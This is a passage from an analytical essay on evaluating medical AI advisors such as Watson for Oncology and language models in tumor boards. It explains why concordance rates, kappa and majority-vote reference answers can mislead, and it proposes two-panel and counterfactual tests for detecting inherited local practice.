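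Pooling the studies does not fix their original problems. Two of the nine came from Somashekhar's group and supplied 1,000 of the 2,463 patients. The breast cancer figure must also use the results of Manipal's second round. The three breast cancer studies had 792 matches among 890 patients, and the two smaller ones had 252 patients between them. Even if all 252 matched, Manipal must have contributed at least 540 matches, well above the 466 or so it found in the first round.

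Excluding cases can also raise the reported agreement. In one of the lung cancer studies, researchers dropped 33 of 182 patients because Watson did not support their cases, then reported 65.8 percent concordance for the other 149. If they had counted the dropped patients as mismatches, concordance would have been 54 percent.

A later and larger review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, combined 18 studies, and its totals come to a lower figure, 73 percent on the looser definition. Some of those studies compared an advisor with a tumor board, and others with individual doctors or with the treatment patients received, which can also reflect cost or a patient's refusal. In breast cancer, Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*, found higher concordance with tumor boards than with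 individual clinicians. They thought this was probably because boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely. That may be right, but the difference also means a hospital can raise its figure by choosing a different comparator.

### Agreement by chance

Two doctors who give most of their patients chemotherapy will often agree even if they judge individual patients quite differently. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

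kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose a board and an advisor each choose chemotherapy for 80 percent of patients and make the same choice in 80 percent of cases. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick chemotherapy in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of cases, and both would pick something else in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. This means that 80 percent agreement is only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

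If the board and the advisor had each chosen chemotherapy for half their patients, the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Because kappa depends on how often each treatment is chosen, it is risky to compare kappas from hospitals that see different patients. Kappa also adds little to raw agreement when there are dozens of possible answers, since chance agreement is then close to zero. It corrects only for chance, so agreement that comes from a habit the board and the advisor share still counts as real agreement.

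The correction matters in a recent study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancer. For *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), Jo, Chong and colleagues gave four language models the summaries of 107 consecutive cases from a South Korean tumor board. Each model chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The researchers asked every question four times, in separate sessions, to see whether the answers changed. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it 72 percent of the time.

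| Model | Concordance, first answer | Kappa, first answer | Concordance, most frequent answer | Kappa, most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.434 | 69.3% | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 0.369 | 68.0% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 0.286 | 74.5% | 0.434 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 0.115 | 66.3% | 0.356 |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 0 | | |

On their first answers, three of the four models matched the board less often than the one-word program would have. Their kappas were still above zero, so they distinguished between some patients, which the one-word program cannot do. They were weakest on surgery, the choice with the most serious consequences. The ranking also depends on which answer counts. GPT-4o ranked highest on first answers, which are what a doctor who asks once would get. Gemini 3 Pro ranked highest on most frequent answers, excluding the few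 cases with a tie.

Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first step, which put the models at a disadvantage. Chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as chemotherapy, so if the board recommended immediate surgery and a model recommended chemotherapy first to shrink the tumor, the study recorded a mismatch even though both plans included surgery.

### Tumor boards and language models

Researchers have continued to use this method since Watson. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients, and 29 of the studies compared a model's recommendations with the board's decisions. For breast cancer alone, concordance ranged from 16 to 94 percent. The reviewers attributed this range to differences in models, question wording and study rigor.

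Many of the studies also lacked basic precautions. Only 8 reported that the assessors did not know whether a recommendation came from the model or the board, and only 9 tested whether the model gave the same answer twice. Only 4 systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones, so in the others a small difference in dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment.

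Measured agreement can depend more on how finely a study divides the options than on which model it tests. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on the cases of 17 patients at a German hospital. One model, gemma-3-12b, matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases (94 percent), but its first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 6 (35 percent). The board aimed for a cure in 15 of the 17 cases, so answering "curative" every time would have scored 88 percent on the easier question. The figures are rough with so few patients, but the gap between 94 and 35 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

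The strongest recent results come from HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026). For difficult cases, it looks up similar patients in a store of more than 2,000 past tumor board discussions. Concordance with the tumor boards was 81.8 percent on 555 cases at a second academic center and 82.8 percent in a silent trial, where the system ran on 64 new cases in real time for a month. A system built on one board's discussions could match that board just by repeating its habits. The result from the second center makes this explanation less likely, although two academic centers may well share habits. HemaGuide's developers list improved patient outcomes among the things they have not yet shown.

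A few researchers now add a second standard. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, checked both GPT-5.4 and the hospital's tumor board against German guidelines for 30 patients who had had surgery. Each followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases, or 70 percent. Both did so in 17 cases, only the model in four, and only the board in another four. If the researchers had used the board as the sole standard, the model would have lost points for following the guidelines where the board had not. The board may have had good reasons that the guidelines do not cover, such as a patient's frailty.

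### When both agree and both are wrong

IBM presented agreement rates as grounds for trust. Its *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* likens the system to a colleague who gives a second opinion. The colleague's view sometimes changes the doctor's mind and sometimes makes the doctor more confident in the plan. Whether that confidence is justified depends on who is right. If there are two possible treatments and one is better for the patient, the doctor and the system can each be right or wrong, which gives four possibilities.

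| | Board chose the better treatment | Board chose the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor agrees | The patient does well, as she would have without the advisor | The patient does worse, and everyone feels reassured |
| Advisor disagrees | The advice does harm if the board follows it | The advice helps if the board follows it |

Concordance measures how often the advisor agrees with the doctors, so it does not distinguish cases where both are right from cases where both are wrong. A developer, like the doctors, may not recognize a shared mistake and may take it as proof that the system works. The advisor improves the choice of treatment only when it is right and the doctors are wrong, and every such case lowers concordance.

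An example with invented numbers shows how misleading concordance can be. Suppose the board and the advisor each choose the better of two treatments for 90 of 100 patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 81 patients and both wrong about 1. Concordance is then 82 percent, and when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82. If they make exactly the same mistakes, concordance is 100 percent, but they are right only 90 times out of 100, no more often than the board alone, so the advisor adds nothing despite its higher concordance. Real advisors probably fall between these two cases, since specialists read the same trials and, like Goldberg's psychologists, may share many of their errors.

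Agreement limits how far an advisor's accuracy can be from a board's, because the two can differ in accuracy only through the cases where they give different answers. If each gives a single answer and they match in 93 percent of cases, the advisor's accuracy is within 7 percentage points of the board's. Manipal's 93 percent does not support a 7-point limit, because it includes the orange list. On green recommendations alone, concordance was 62 percent even after the second look, which leaves a margin of 38 points. The limit also doesn't help much if nobody knows how accurate the board is.

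Kaul and Khurshid found a real case where the margin is wide. In OpenAI's HealthBench, the language model GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets the physicians' criteria. To check its grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from clinicians and concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with one another. One criterion is that an answer contains no factual errors. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged this for 5,105 items.

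| GPT-4.1's judgment | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| No | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1, acting as the grader, had a raw agreement rate of 78.5 percent with a clinician, and the two clinicians had a rate of 75.4 percent with each other. These rates do not establish that the grader is as good as a clinician, because the data contain no independent record of which answers had errors. Kaul and Khurshid showed that the data would fit very different accounts of which answers did.

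If all three had been right on the 3,380 items (3,175 + 205) where they agreed, and GPT-4.1 had been wrong on the rest, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2 percent accurate and the clinicians about 88 percent. If GPT-4.1 had instead been right on every item, the clinicians would be 78.5 percent accurate. Both cases fit the judgments in the table. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the clinicians is 21.5 points in either direction, which is the share of judgments on which they differed.

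Neither extreme is likely, and it is reasonable to think that two clinicians who agree are usually right. Even if they always are, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66 to 91 percent, because the correct answers to the 1,258 items on which the clinicians disagreed are still unknown. Narrowing the range further would require checking the disputed answers against evidence from outside the panel.

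### Uses of a concordance study

Concordance is still a good test of basic competence. When every qualified doctor would give the same answer, an advisor that gives a different one has almost certainly failed, and an evaluator can detect this without waiting for outcomes or exposing patients to the advice. Coiera called such measures a technical checkpoint on the way to a proper clinical trial. A low score on routine cases would be a good reason not to proceed to the trial.

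An evaluator measuring agreement should define a match in advance and include every consecutive patient, even those the advisor cannot handle. If clinicians can revise their answers, they should review all of them or a random sample. Several of the results above would have looked less impressive alongside kappa and the score for always giving the most common answer.

Individual disagreements are often more informative than the rate of agreement. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient for whom Watson ruled out a standard drug combination because a blood test suggested poor kidney function. The doctors suspected a passing abnormality, repeated the test a week later and gave the drugs. In another case, Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation for a lung cancer patient who also had active tuberculosis. The treatment could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly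 and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. Comparing Watson's advice with local doctors' decisions revealed this gross error.

Mismatches can also reveal something the experts missed. In the study by Buhr and colleagues, the board made its decision first and then read the models' recommendations. For one of the 17 patients, gemma-3-12b flagged a CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added an examination to its plan.

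## How to detect inherited local practice

A recommendation is inherited local practice if the advisor gives it because the home institution works that way, not because evidence favors it. Watson for Oncology's advice to give CMF chemotherapy to the 77-year-old woman with early breast cancer may have been an example. To confirm that, an evaluator would need to know whether Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors choose CMF for such patients when doctors elsewhere do not, and whether good evidence supports that choice. Comparing hospitals can show where a recommendation came from, but evaluators need trials or outcome data to judge whether it is good.

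### Other reasons for a disagreement

When an advisor contradicts a doctor in another country, the home hospital's habits are only one possible cause.

| Cause | Example | How an evaluator could recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The advisor overlooks an active infection | The home experts reject the advice too |
| Different patients | A drug works less well in people with a gene variant that is common locally | The advice suits the home hospital's patients but not the local ones |
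| Different drug supply, insurance or guidelines | Local insurance does not cover the recommended drug | Local doctors would choose the drug if they could |
| Inherited local practice | The home hospital prefers one of two standard drug combinations | Home experts endorse the advice, outside experts with the same patients and drugs do not, and evidence does not favor it |

*Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price 2019) gives clopidogrel as an example of how patients can differ. The drug, used to prevent heart attacks and strokes, works less well in people with a certain gene variant. About 10 to 20 percent of people of European ancestry have the variant, compared with 23 to 45 percent of people of East Asian descent and 40 to 77 percent of Pacific Islanders. An advisor trained mostly on patients of European ancestry might recommend the drug too often in Hawaii.

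A difference between patient populations matters less if the advisor takes it into account. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, 26 percent of the lung cancer patients at a Beijing hospital had mutations in the EGFR gene, compared with the usual 15 percent or so in Europe and America. Watson took the mutation into account, so a higher share of such patients changes how often it gives each recommendation without making any of them wrong.

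Hospitals also differ in what they can do safely. Price, a law professor, imagines a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects. It may be the best choice at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where specialist nurses watch for trouble, but dangerous at a small community hospital. Sloan Kettering's preference for it would reflect a real difference in how well the treatment works there, not just habit. This problem is harder to notice than a missing drug. Doctors will ignore advice to use a drug they can't get, but they may follow this advice and harm the patient. Price said in 2019 that he could not yet point to a case where this had happened.

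### Watson for Oncology abroad

Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, tested Watson in 2017 on 31 invented patients. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, another third were roughly similar, and the rest were completely different. The hospital decided not to buy the system. In the investigation reprinted by Scientific American, Leif Jensen, who directed the center that includes the oncology department, complained that Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones.

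The Danish doctors trusted Danish and Nordic research more, partly because those countries keep registries of all their cancer patients. That is a reasonable argument about data quality, but Danish doctors would probably also think well of studies of Danish patients.

Dutch researchers tested whether national guidelines could explain such disagreements. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) invented 190 patients who had had surgery for colon cancer, covering every branch of the Dutch guideline. In 36 percent of the cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and in another 51 percent it only listed such chemotherapy for consideration. When they compared the same advice with the American NCCN guideline, they found no such discrepancies.

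Watson's extra chemotherapy therefore looks like general American practice rather than a peculiarity of one New York hospital. Keikes and colleagues did not try to decide which country was right. Because they chose cases to cover the guideline rather than to resemble a typical group of patients, their percentages are also a poor guide to how often Dutch doctors would have disagreed with Watson in the clinic.

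*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, a study at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea, comes closer to isolating one hospital's preferences. The hospital's tumor board chose one of Watson's green treatments for 46.4 percent of 69 patients, and a green or orange one for 87.0 percent. The board followed the NCCN guideline in 97.1 percent of cases, and Watson followed it in 92.8 percent according to the paper's results table, or 88.4 percent according to its abstract. So most of the time, the board and Watson were choosing from the same American guideline but ranking its options differently.

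Some of the differences were due to cost. Both Watson and the board recommended regorafenib for some patients with advanced rectal cancer, but it was expensive and national insurance did not cover it, so some of them received an older drug. Other differences look more like preference. For advanced rectal cancer, Watson preferred the drug combination FOLFIRI to FOLFOX, although doctors use both and consider them about equally effective. The researchers thought this ranking probably came from Watson's training in New York.

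The same hospital also studied stomach cancer, which is much more common in Korea than in the United States. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found that Watson rated the board's choice green for 41.5 percent of 65 patients and green or orange for 87.7 percent. Korean doctors routinely use S-1, a drug that American doctors do not use and Watson did not include.

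*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021) compared Watson's treatments with those patients had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, using 313 pairs for four common cancers. It included only cases where Watson's treatment was available in the country, so drug supply could not explain any differences. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's own oncologists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

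| Panel's verdict on the 147 pairs that differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel found Watson's treatment acceptable in 72 of these pairs (49 percent) and Bumrungrad's in 100 (68 percent). But it defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practices, so the study, which IBM funded, measured how closely Watson followed those practices. The panel did not know the source of each treatment, which prevented prejudice against the computer, but it could still prefer the treatments it was used to.

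The highest agreement came from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) compared Watson with the hospital's tumor board on 250 patients, and each made its recommendations without access to the other's. Watson rated the board's choice green or orange in 91 percent of cases. The board used American guidelines alongside European and Chinese ones, which may be why it agreed with Watson much more often than the Danes did. The researchers also excluded patients who refused standard treatment and cases that Watson did not support.

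Aikemu and colleagues found what may be the best candidate for inherited local practice. The board gave cetuximab, a targeted drug, to patients with metastatic rectal cancer whose tumors lacked certain mutations. The NCCN guideline recommended this, but Watson did not offer it. Aikemu and colleagues suspected that Memorial Sloan Kettering had a different strategy. The researchers in Incheon had noticed that Watson treated cetuximab with FOLFIRI, which doctors often recommend for advanced colon cancer, as having little evidence. Since researchers in two countries noticed similar gaps, the cause was probably in Watson. But neither group asked the doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering what they would have done, so the gap could also have been an error.

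### Why low agreement does not mean bad advice

A disagreement lowers the agreement rate whether Watson or the local doctors have made the worse choice.

In the Korean colorectal study, Watson recommended observation without chemotherapy for stage II patients whose tumors had high microsatellite instability. The researchers say most doctors might still give chemotherapy to such a patient with other risk factors. But they also cite several studies in which patients with high microsatellite instability did not benefit from the standard chemotherapy drug, so Watson's recommendation may well have been right in these cases.

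Two other studies had similarly low agreement for nearly opposite reasons. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* describes a study by Lee and colleagues of metastatic colorectal cancer in South Korea. Agreement fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent after national insurance began to pay for newer biologic drugs, because doctors switched to them while Watson kept recommending the older ones. Zhao and colleagues found 27.5 percent agreement for metastatic breast cancer in China. About 40 percent of the disagreements arose because Chinese doctors could not yet get a newer class of drugs. The agreement rates alone would not have shown that Watson was behind local practice in Korea and ahead of it in China.

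Disagreements can also arise because recommended treatments change between a patient's care and the later review. The Beijing lung cancer study used a 2019 version of Watson to review patients treated between 2014 and 2018. That version ranked newer immunotherapy drugs first, but Chinese regulators had not approved them when most of the patients needed them. As a result, only five patients had received a treatment that Watson marked green. In Thailand, a gap of a year or more between treatment and review may explain why the panel rejected some of its own hospital's decisions.

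Survival data from Shanghai can't settle the matter because the comparison is confounded. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer than the others, but the oldest patients were more likely to be in the group where Watson and the doctors disagreed. Doctors there did not recommend aggressive treatment such as chemotherapy for patients over 80, while Watson still recommended standard drug treatment for them. Aikemu and colleagues acknowledge that age and more serious disease probably explain much of the difference in survival.

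### Comparing two panels

A better test should include the home institution's opinion, which all these studies lacked. The evaluator gives the same written cases to a panel at the home hospital and a panel elsewhere. Neither panel sees the advisor's answers or the other panel's. Both panels should answer at about the same date. They should also assume that every drug is available and paid for, because otherwise the test will confuse doctors' preferences with the effects of their insurance systems.

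Suppose the panels review 200 cases, with these invented results:

| | Cases | Advisor matches both | Matches home only | Matches outsiders only | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels agree | 130 | 122 | | | 8 |
| Panels differ | 70 | | 58 | 8 | 4 |
| All cases | 200 | 122 | 58 | 8 | 12 |

The advisor agrees with the home panel in 122 + 58 = 180 cases, or 90 percent, and with the outside panel in 122 + 8 = 130 cases, or 65 percent. An evaluator at the home hospital would probably be pleased with the advisor, and one at the outside hospital would probably reject it.

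The 70 cases on which the panels differ are the most informative. The advisor matches the home panel in 58 of them and the outside panel in 8. If it were equally likely to match either panel, a split at least this favorable to the home panel would happen less than once in a billion tries. The advisor has learned the home hospital's way of deciding these cases.

The split doesn't show which panel is right. If trials favored the home panel's choice in most of the 58 cases, the outside doctors would have good reason to change their practice. If trials favored the outside panel's choice, the advisor would be spreading a worse practice. If nobody had run a relevant trial, the recommendation would be inherited local practice, and users should know that experts elsewhere would choose differently.

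The 12 cases where the advisor matches neither panel are also worth checking, especially the 8 where the panels agree with each other. The home hospital's preferences cannot explain these, so they are the most likely to be plain errors.

The test needs enough disputed cases to distinguish a leaning from chance. With only 12, an advisor with no leaning would match the home panel at least 8 times in about one test out of five. Evaluators can get more by including later-line treatments, where doctors disagree more often. The work is manageable because 200 cases would take each physician about 17 to 23 hours, at the 5 to 7 minutes per case that Andrew Seidman estimated for training Watson.

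Adding panels would show how local the practice is. If other American hospitals agree with the home panel, the advisor has learned American practice, as in the Dutch study. If the home hospital's other doctors disagree with those who trained the advisor, it has learned the preferences of a few individuals. That is a real possibility for Watson, because few doctors trained it for each cancer.

### Personal style within one hospital

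A radiotherapy study shows how much doctors at a single hospital can differ. A radiotherapy plan sets out how the beams will cover the target while sparing nearby organs. Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, studied 20 breast cancer patients at a hospital in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. For each patient, they prepared one plan by hand and two with AI models trained on the hospital's own data. Four radiation oncologists then ranked the three plans without knowing how each had been made.

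One of the four oncologists always ranked the manual plan above both AI plans, and another preferred an AI plan for only one patient. The other two preferred the AI plans fairly often. The disagreement seems to be partly a matter of style. The two who liked the AI plans praised how well the full prescribed dose covered the target, while the oncologist who always chose the manual plan looked for coverage with 95 percent of the dose.

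These preferences had little to do with whether the plans were usable. All four oncologists accepted 90 percent of one model's plans and 95 percent of the other's, compared with 90 percent of the manual plans. If the hospital had asked only the two skeptics which plan they preferred, it might have concluded that the AI was inferior. If one of them had supplied all the training plans, the AI would probably have learned that person's style.

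An AI advisor can also reproduce a practice that its institution has since changed. After the models were trained, the hospital added a limit on the average dose to the target. The AI plans gave slightly higher average doses than the manual plans, and the researchers thought the new limit might be part of the reason.

### Recording the reason for each disagreement

An evaluator who cannot recruit two panels can still sort disagreements by cause, as Choi and colleagues did for the 38 stomach cancer patients whose treatment was not one of Watson's green options.

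| Main difference or reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| After surgery, the board chose S-1 and Watson chose chemotherapy with radiation | 13 |
| After surgery, the board chose S-1 and Watson chose a different drug combination | 6 |
| Different chemotherapy for metastatic HER2-positive cancer | 11 |
| Patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| Patient could not afford a drug that insurance did not cover | 3 |
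| Patient's medical history | 2 |

Patients' wishes, finances and medical histories account for only 8 of the 38 disagreements. The rest are harder to classify. American doctors did not use S-1, so Watson could not learn when to recommend it. But drug supply cannot fully explain the first group, because Korean doctors generally prefer chemotherapy alone after surgery, while American doctors add radiation.

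The group of 11 disagreements shows why coding needs care. The table presents it as a difference in chemotherapy, but the text says that Korean insurance did not cover the combinations Watson recommended for these HER2-positive patients. Insurance could therefore explain 3 disagreements or as many as 14, depending on how the 11 are coded. The figure of 11 is also doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports only nine HER2-positive patients in the whole study, five of them among the disagreements.

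In a larger Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, also covered by the 2026 systematic review, doctors attributed 48 percent of their disagreements with Watson to their own clinical judgment, 33 percent to Watson departing from the American NCCN guideline, 11 percent to treatments unavailable in China, and 8 percent to treatments Watson did not offer. The departures from the guideline are the best place to look for Memorial Sloan Kettering's own habits. The "clinical judgment" category is too vague to be much use, because it could cover a good reason specific to the patient or a habit of the Chinese hospital.

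Local doctors who explain their own decisions are likely to judge them generously. It would be better for two people, one of them from outside the hospital, to code each disagreement independently and to publish the reasons case by case.

### Changing one detail

Another way to find the cause of a disagreement is to change one fact and see whether the disagreement disappears. The Beijing researchers did this retrospectively. Watson's advice matched their hospital's treatment for 121 of 165 lung cancer patients, or 73.3 percent. Another 28 patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which Chinese regulators had approved and American regulators had not. When the researchers counted these as equivalent to two similar drugs that Watson covered, agreement rose to 149 of 165, or 90.3 percent. Differences in drug approval therefore explained most of the disagreement, provided the drugs are equivalent.

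An evaluator with a working advisor can edit the case directly. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a researcher who asked GPT-4 about a short boy with low growth hormone levels. It recommended growth hormone when told to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave reasons to deny the treatment when told to answer as an insurance company's representative. The facts about the boy were identical, so the assigned role must have made the difference.

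To detect inherited local practice, the evaluator would change only the hospital's location, or only the list of available drugs. Moving a patient from New York to Incheon should not change the advice if the drugs, insurance and staff stay the same. Removing a drug from the list should change the advice if the advisor had recommended that drug. Both edits are necessary because an advisor that cannot take drug supply into account will pass the location test but still recommend a drug that is unavailable.

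The same cases can be reused whenever the developer updates the system. Keikes and colleagues suggest regularly running a fixed set of test patients through the system, so that doctors find out when the advice changes for some group. This would have helped with Watson, because IBM released new versions often and the foreign studies used several of them.

### Retraining on another hospital's answers

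The most direct test is to retrain the advisor on the same cases with the same method, but with answers from another hospital's experts. If its advice on a disputed case changes, the original advice depended on who supplied the answers. If not, the advice has another source, such as a guideline that the developer built into the system. Watson's customers could not run this test because they could not retrain the advisor.

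*Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy* (2020) describes a model that predicts how the radiation dose should be distributed in the body. The researchers adapted it to three planning styles used within one institution, with 14 to 29 cases per style, and to another institution's style, with 20 cases. After adaptation, the overlap between the predicted and actual dose regions averaged 0.88 to 0.95 for the internal styles and 0.92 to 0.96 for the outside one, where 1 is a perfect match.

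A small number of cases was enough because the model already knew the basics of dose planning and only had to learn a new style. Learning to choose between surgery and several drug combinations might take many more. The experiment also did not test which style was best for patients, because success meant matching each group's existing plans.

### Local customization

IBM responded to complaints from abroad by saying that hospitals could adapt Watson to local treatment practices, drug availability and costs, and that new tools made this faster and cheaper. In *Harvard Researchers Warn Contextual Errors May Limit Medical AI Across Clinical Settings*, Gaulin reports a more recent proposal called "context switching", a framework to help medical AI adapt to different clinical environments.

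During Ruijin Hospital's study, its doctors sent Watson's developers eight suggestions for customizing the system, including one to stop recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. The developers acted on six. Watson's agreement with the Ruijin board then rose in most treatment groups, although it dipped again in some of them among the last 50 patients. Some of the changes, such as considering a patient's previous treatment, probably improved the advice. But agreement was bound to rise once the board had begun to correct the system, so the increase is weak evidence that patients would do better.

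Customization works best for facts about the hospital, such as which drugs it can get, what insurance covers, and whether the staff can manage dangerous side effects. Changing Watson's preferences to match local ones is riskier. In the two-panel example, customizing the advisor to match the outside panel in all 70 disputed cases would raise its agreement with that panel from 65 to 96 percent. But this would not show which panel was right, and the outside doctors would lose a second opinion on the cases where they might need one.

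Price warns against too much tailoring for a similar reason. An advisor trained only in rural Indian clinics would suit other rural Indian clinics, but it would lack the knowledge of doctors with more training and better equipment.

Doctors at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok came to the same objection after using Watson. The hospital had added local treatments to the system, but Nan Chen, who managed the program, said his doctors saw little point in having Watson repeat what they had just taught it. Chen thought the modified system was far more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. That hospital followed nearly all of Watson's advice, which was based on the preferences of a few doctors in New York, with adjustments made at Bumrungrad.

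## Cases on which experts disagree

The two-panel test identifies cases on which home and outside experts disagree. In some, one panel has made a mistake. Others are contested cases, where qualified experts with the same information recommend different things for defensible reasons. If an evaluation allows only one correct answer, an advisor can lose points on a contested case for a recommendation that many qualified experts would make.

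Two good oncologists could read the same record of a patient with stage III colon cancer and choose different chemotherapy after surgery. The NCCN guideline permits two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX. CAPOX replaces an infused drug in FOLFOX with tablets. According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, tolerance of oxaliplatin (a drug in both combinations) and preferences about the length of treatment.

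### Three sources of disagreement

Experts can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking a test result, misremembering a trial, or judging the same case inconsistently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For samples with atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. A difference in values can't explain why someone disagrees with their own earlier reading of the same slide.

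Missing information can also cause experts to disagree. If the record doesn't say how well a patient's kidneys work, one oncologist may assume they are normal and another may assume they are impaired. A test result would probably resolve the disagreement. The record may also leave out what the patient wants. If she has said that she can't travel for infusions, oncologists who know this may agree on whether to use FOLFOX or CAPOX.

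A case is contested in the strict sense only if experts still disagree when they all have the facts and none has made a mistake. There may be too little evidence to settle the question, as with the bladder cancer patient in Watson's training session. Or the experts may differ on how many months of side effects a small gain in survival is worth.

An evaluator can sort disagreements by trying to resolve them. When experts see one another's reasons, someone who overlooked a result will usually change their answer. When the evaluator adds a missing fact, experts who had made different assumptions about it should move toward the same answer. If experts still disagree after both steps, the disagreement is probably defensible, although a stubborn expert can also prolong an unjustified one.

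### What a majority vote hides

Most evaluations settle disagreements by majority vote. If three experts choose FOLFOX and two choose CAPOX, the reference answer is FOLFOX, as it would be if all five had chosen it. Gitau objects that this removes any record that a case was borderline, and points to soft labels as an alternative. A soft label records the split, here 60 percent FOLFOX and 40 percent CAPOX.

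The result of a vote can also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 60 percent of all qualified oncologists would choose FOLFOX for a certain patient and 40 percent would choose CAPOX. A randomly chosen panel of three will have a majority for CAPOX about 35 percent of the time, and an advisor that recommends FOLFOX will then lose a point. About 28 percent of panels will be unanimous, so nobody will notice that the case is contested.

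Calling in another expert to break a tie does not solve this. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that a different adjudicator might have produced a different majority, and they treat the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion.

A panel from one hospital hides even more disagreement because its members share habits. If 90 percent of a hospital's doctors prefer FOLFOX, a panel of three of them will be unanimous 73 percent of the time. Adding colleagues from the same hospital only makes the preference look firmer, while one doctor from elsewhere might have revealed the dispute. Combining answers from several hospitals helps only if the evaluator records each answer's source. Otherwise, as Gitau notes, local conventions are lost in a single set of labels.

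### A reference standard that reviewers could not challenge

Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models on 2,005 oncology questions, 1,586 from NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A program compared each model's reply with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

To check the program, two oncologists reviewed its verdicts on a sample of 225 questions. They agreed with it in 228 of 245 usable judgments, or 93 percent. But the researchers had told them to judge whether the verdict was fair given the reference answer, not to reassess the reference answer. An oncologist who thought the reference answer was debatable could say so only in an optional comment.

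The reviewers judged verdicts against fixed reference answers because the questions covered 69 types of cancer, and no two oncologists specialize in all of them. Judging this way requires only general training in oncology, so two reviewers could cover the whole range. This is a reasonable way to test a scoring program, but the 93 percent is not evidence that the reference answers are right.

The researchers had two other oncologists, who saw no model output, review 80 of the reference answers, all to questions that none of the nine models had answered correctly. Both reviewers called the answer wrong in only 2 cases, and at least one did so in 3. However, they could also mark an answer as "arguable". Contested cases would be among these answers, which the error rate does not include.

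Experts may disagree on many of the guideline questions, because in 920 of the 1,586 the guideline permits two or more treatments at that point in the patient's care. The paper is inconsistent about what a model should do in these cases. According to the methods section, the model must select the option that suits the patient, but the results section includes all 920 among the questions where the model should first ask for more information.

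For the case-report questions, the reference answer is the treatment the patient's own doctors prescribed. Journals prefer unusual cases, so many of these treatments are unusual. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned the guideline can still miss such an answer. For 66 percent of the case-report questions and 36 percent of the guideline questions, no model gave the reference answer.

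### How much experts disagree

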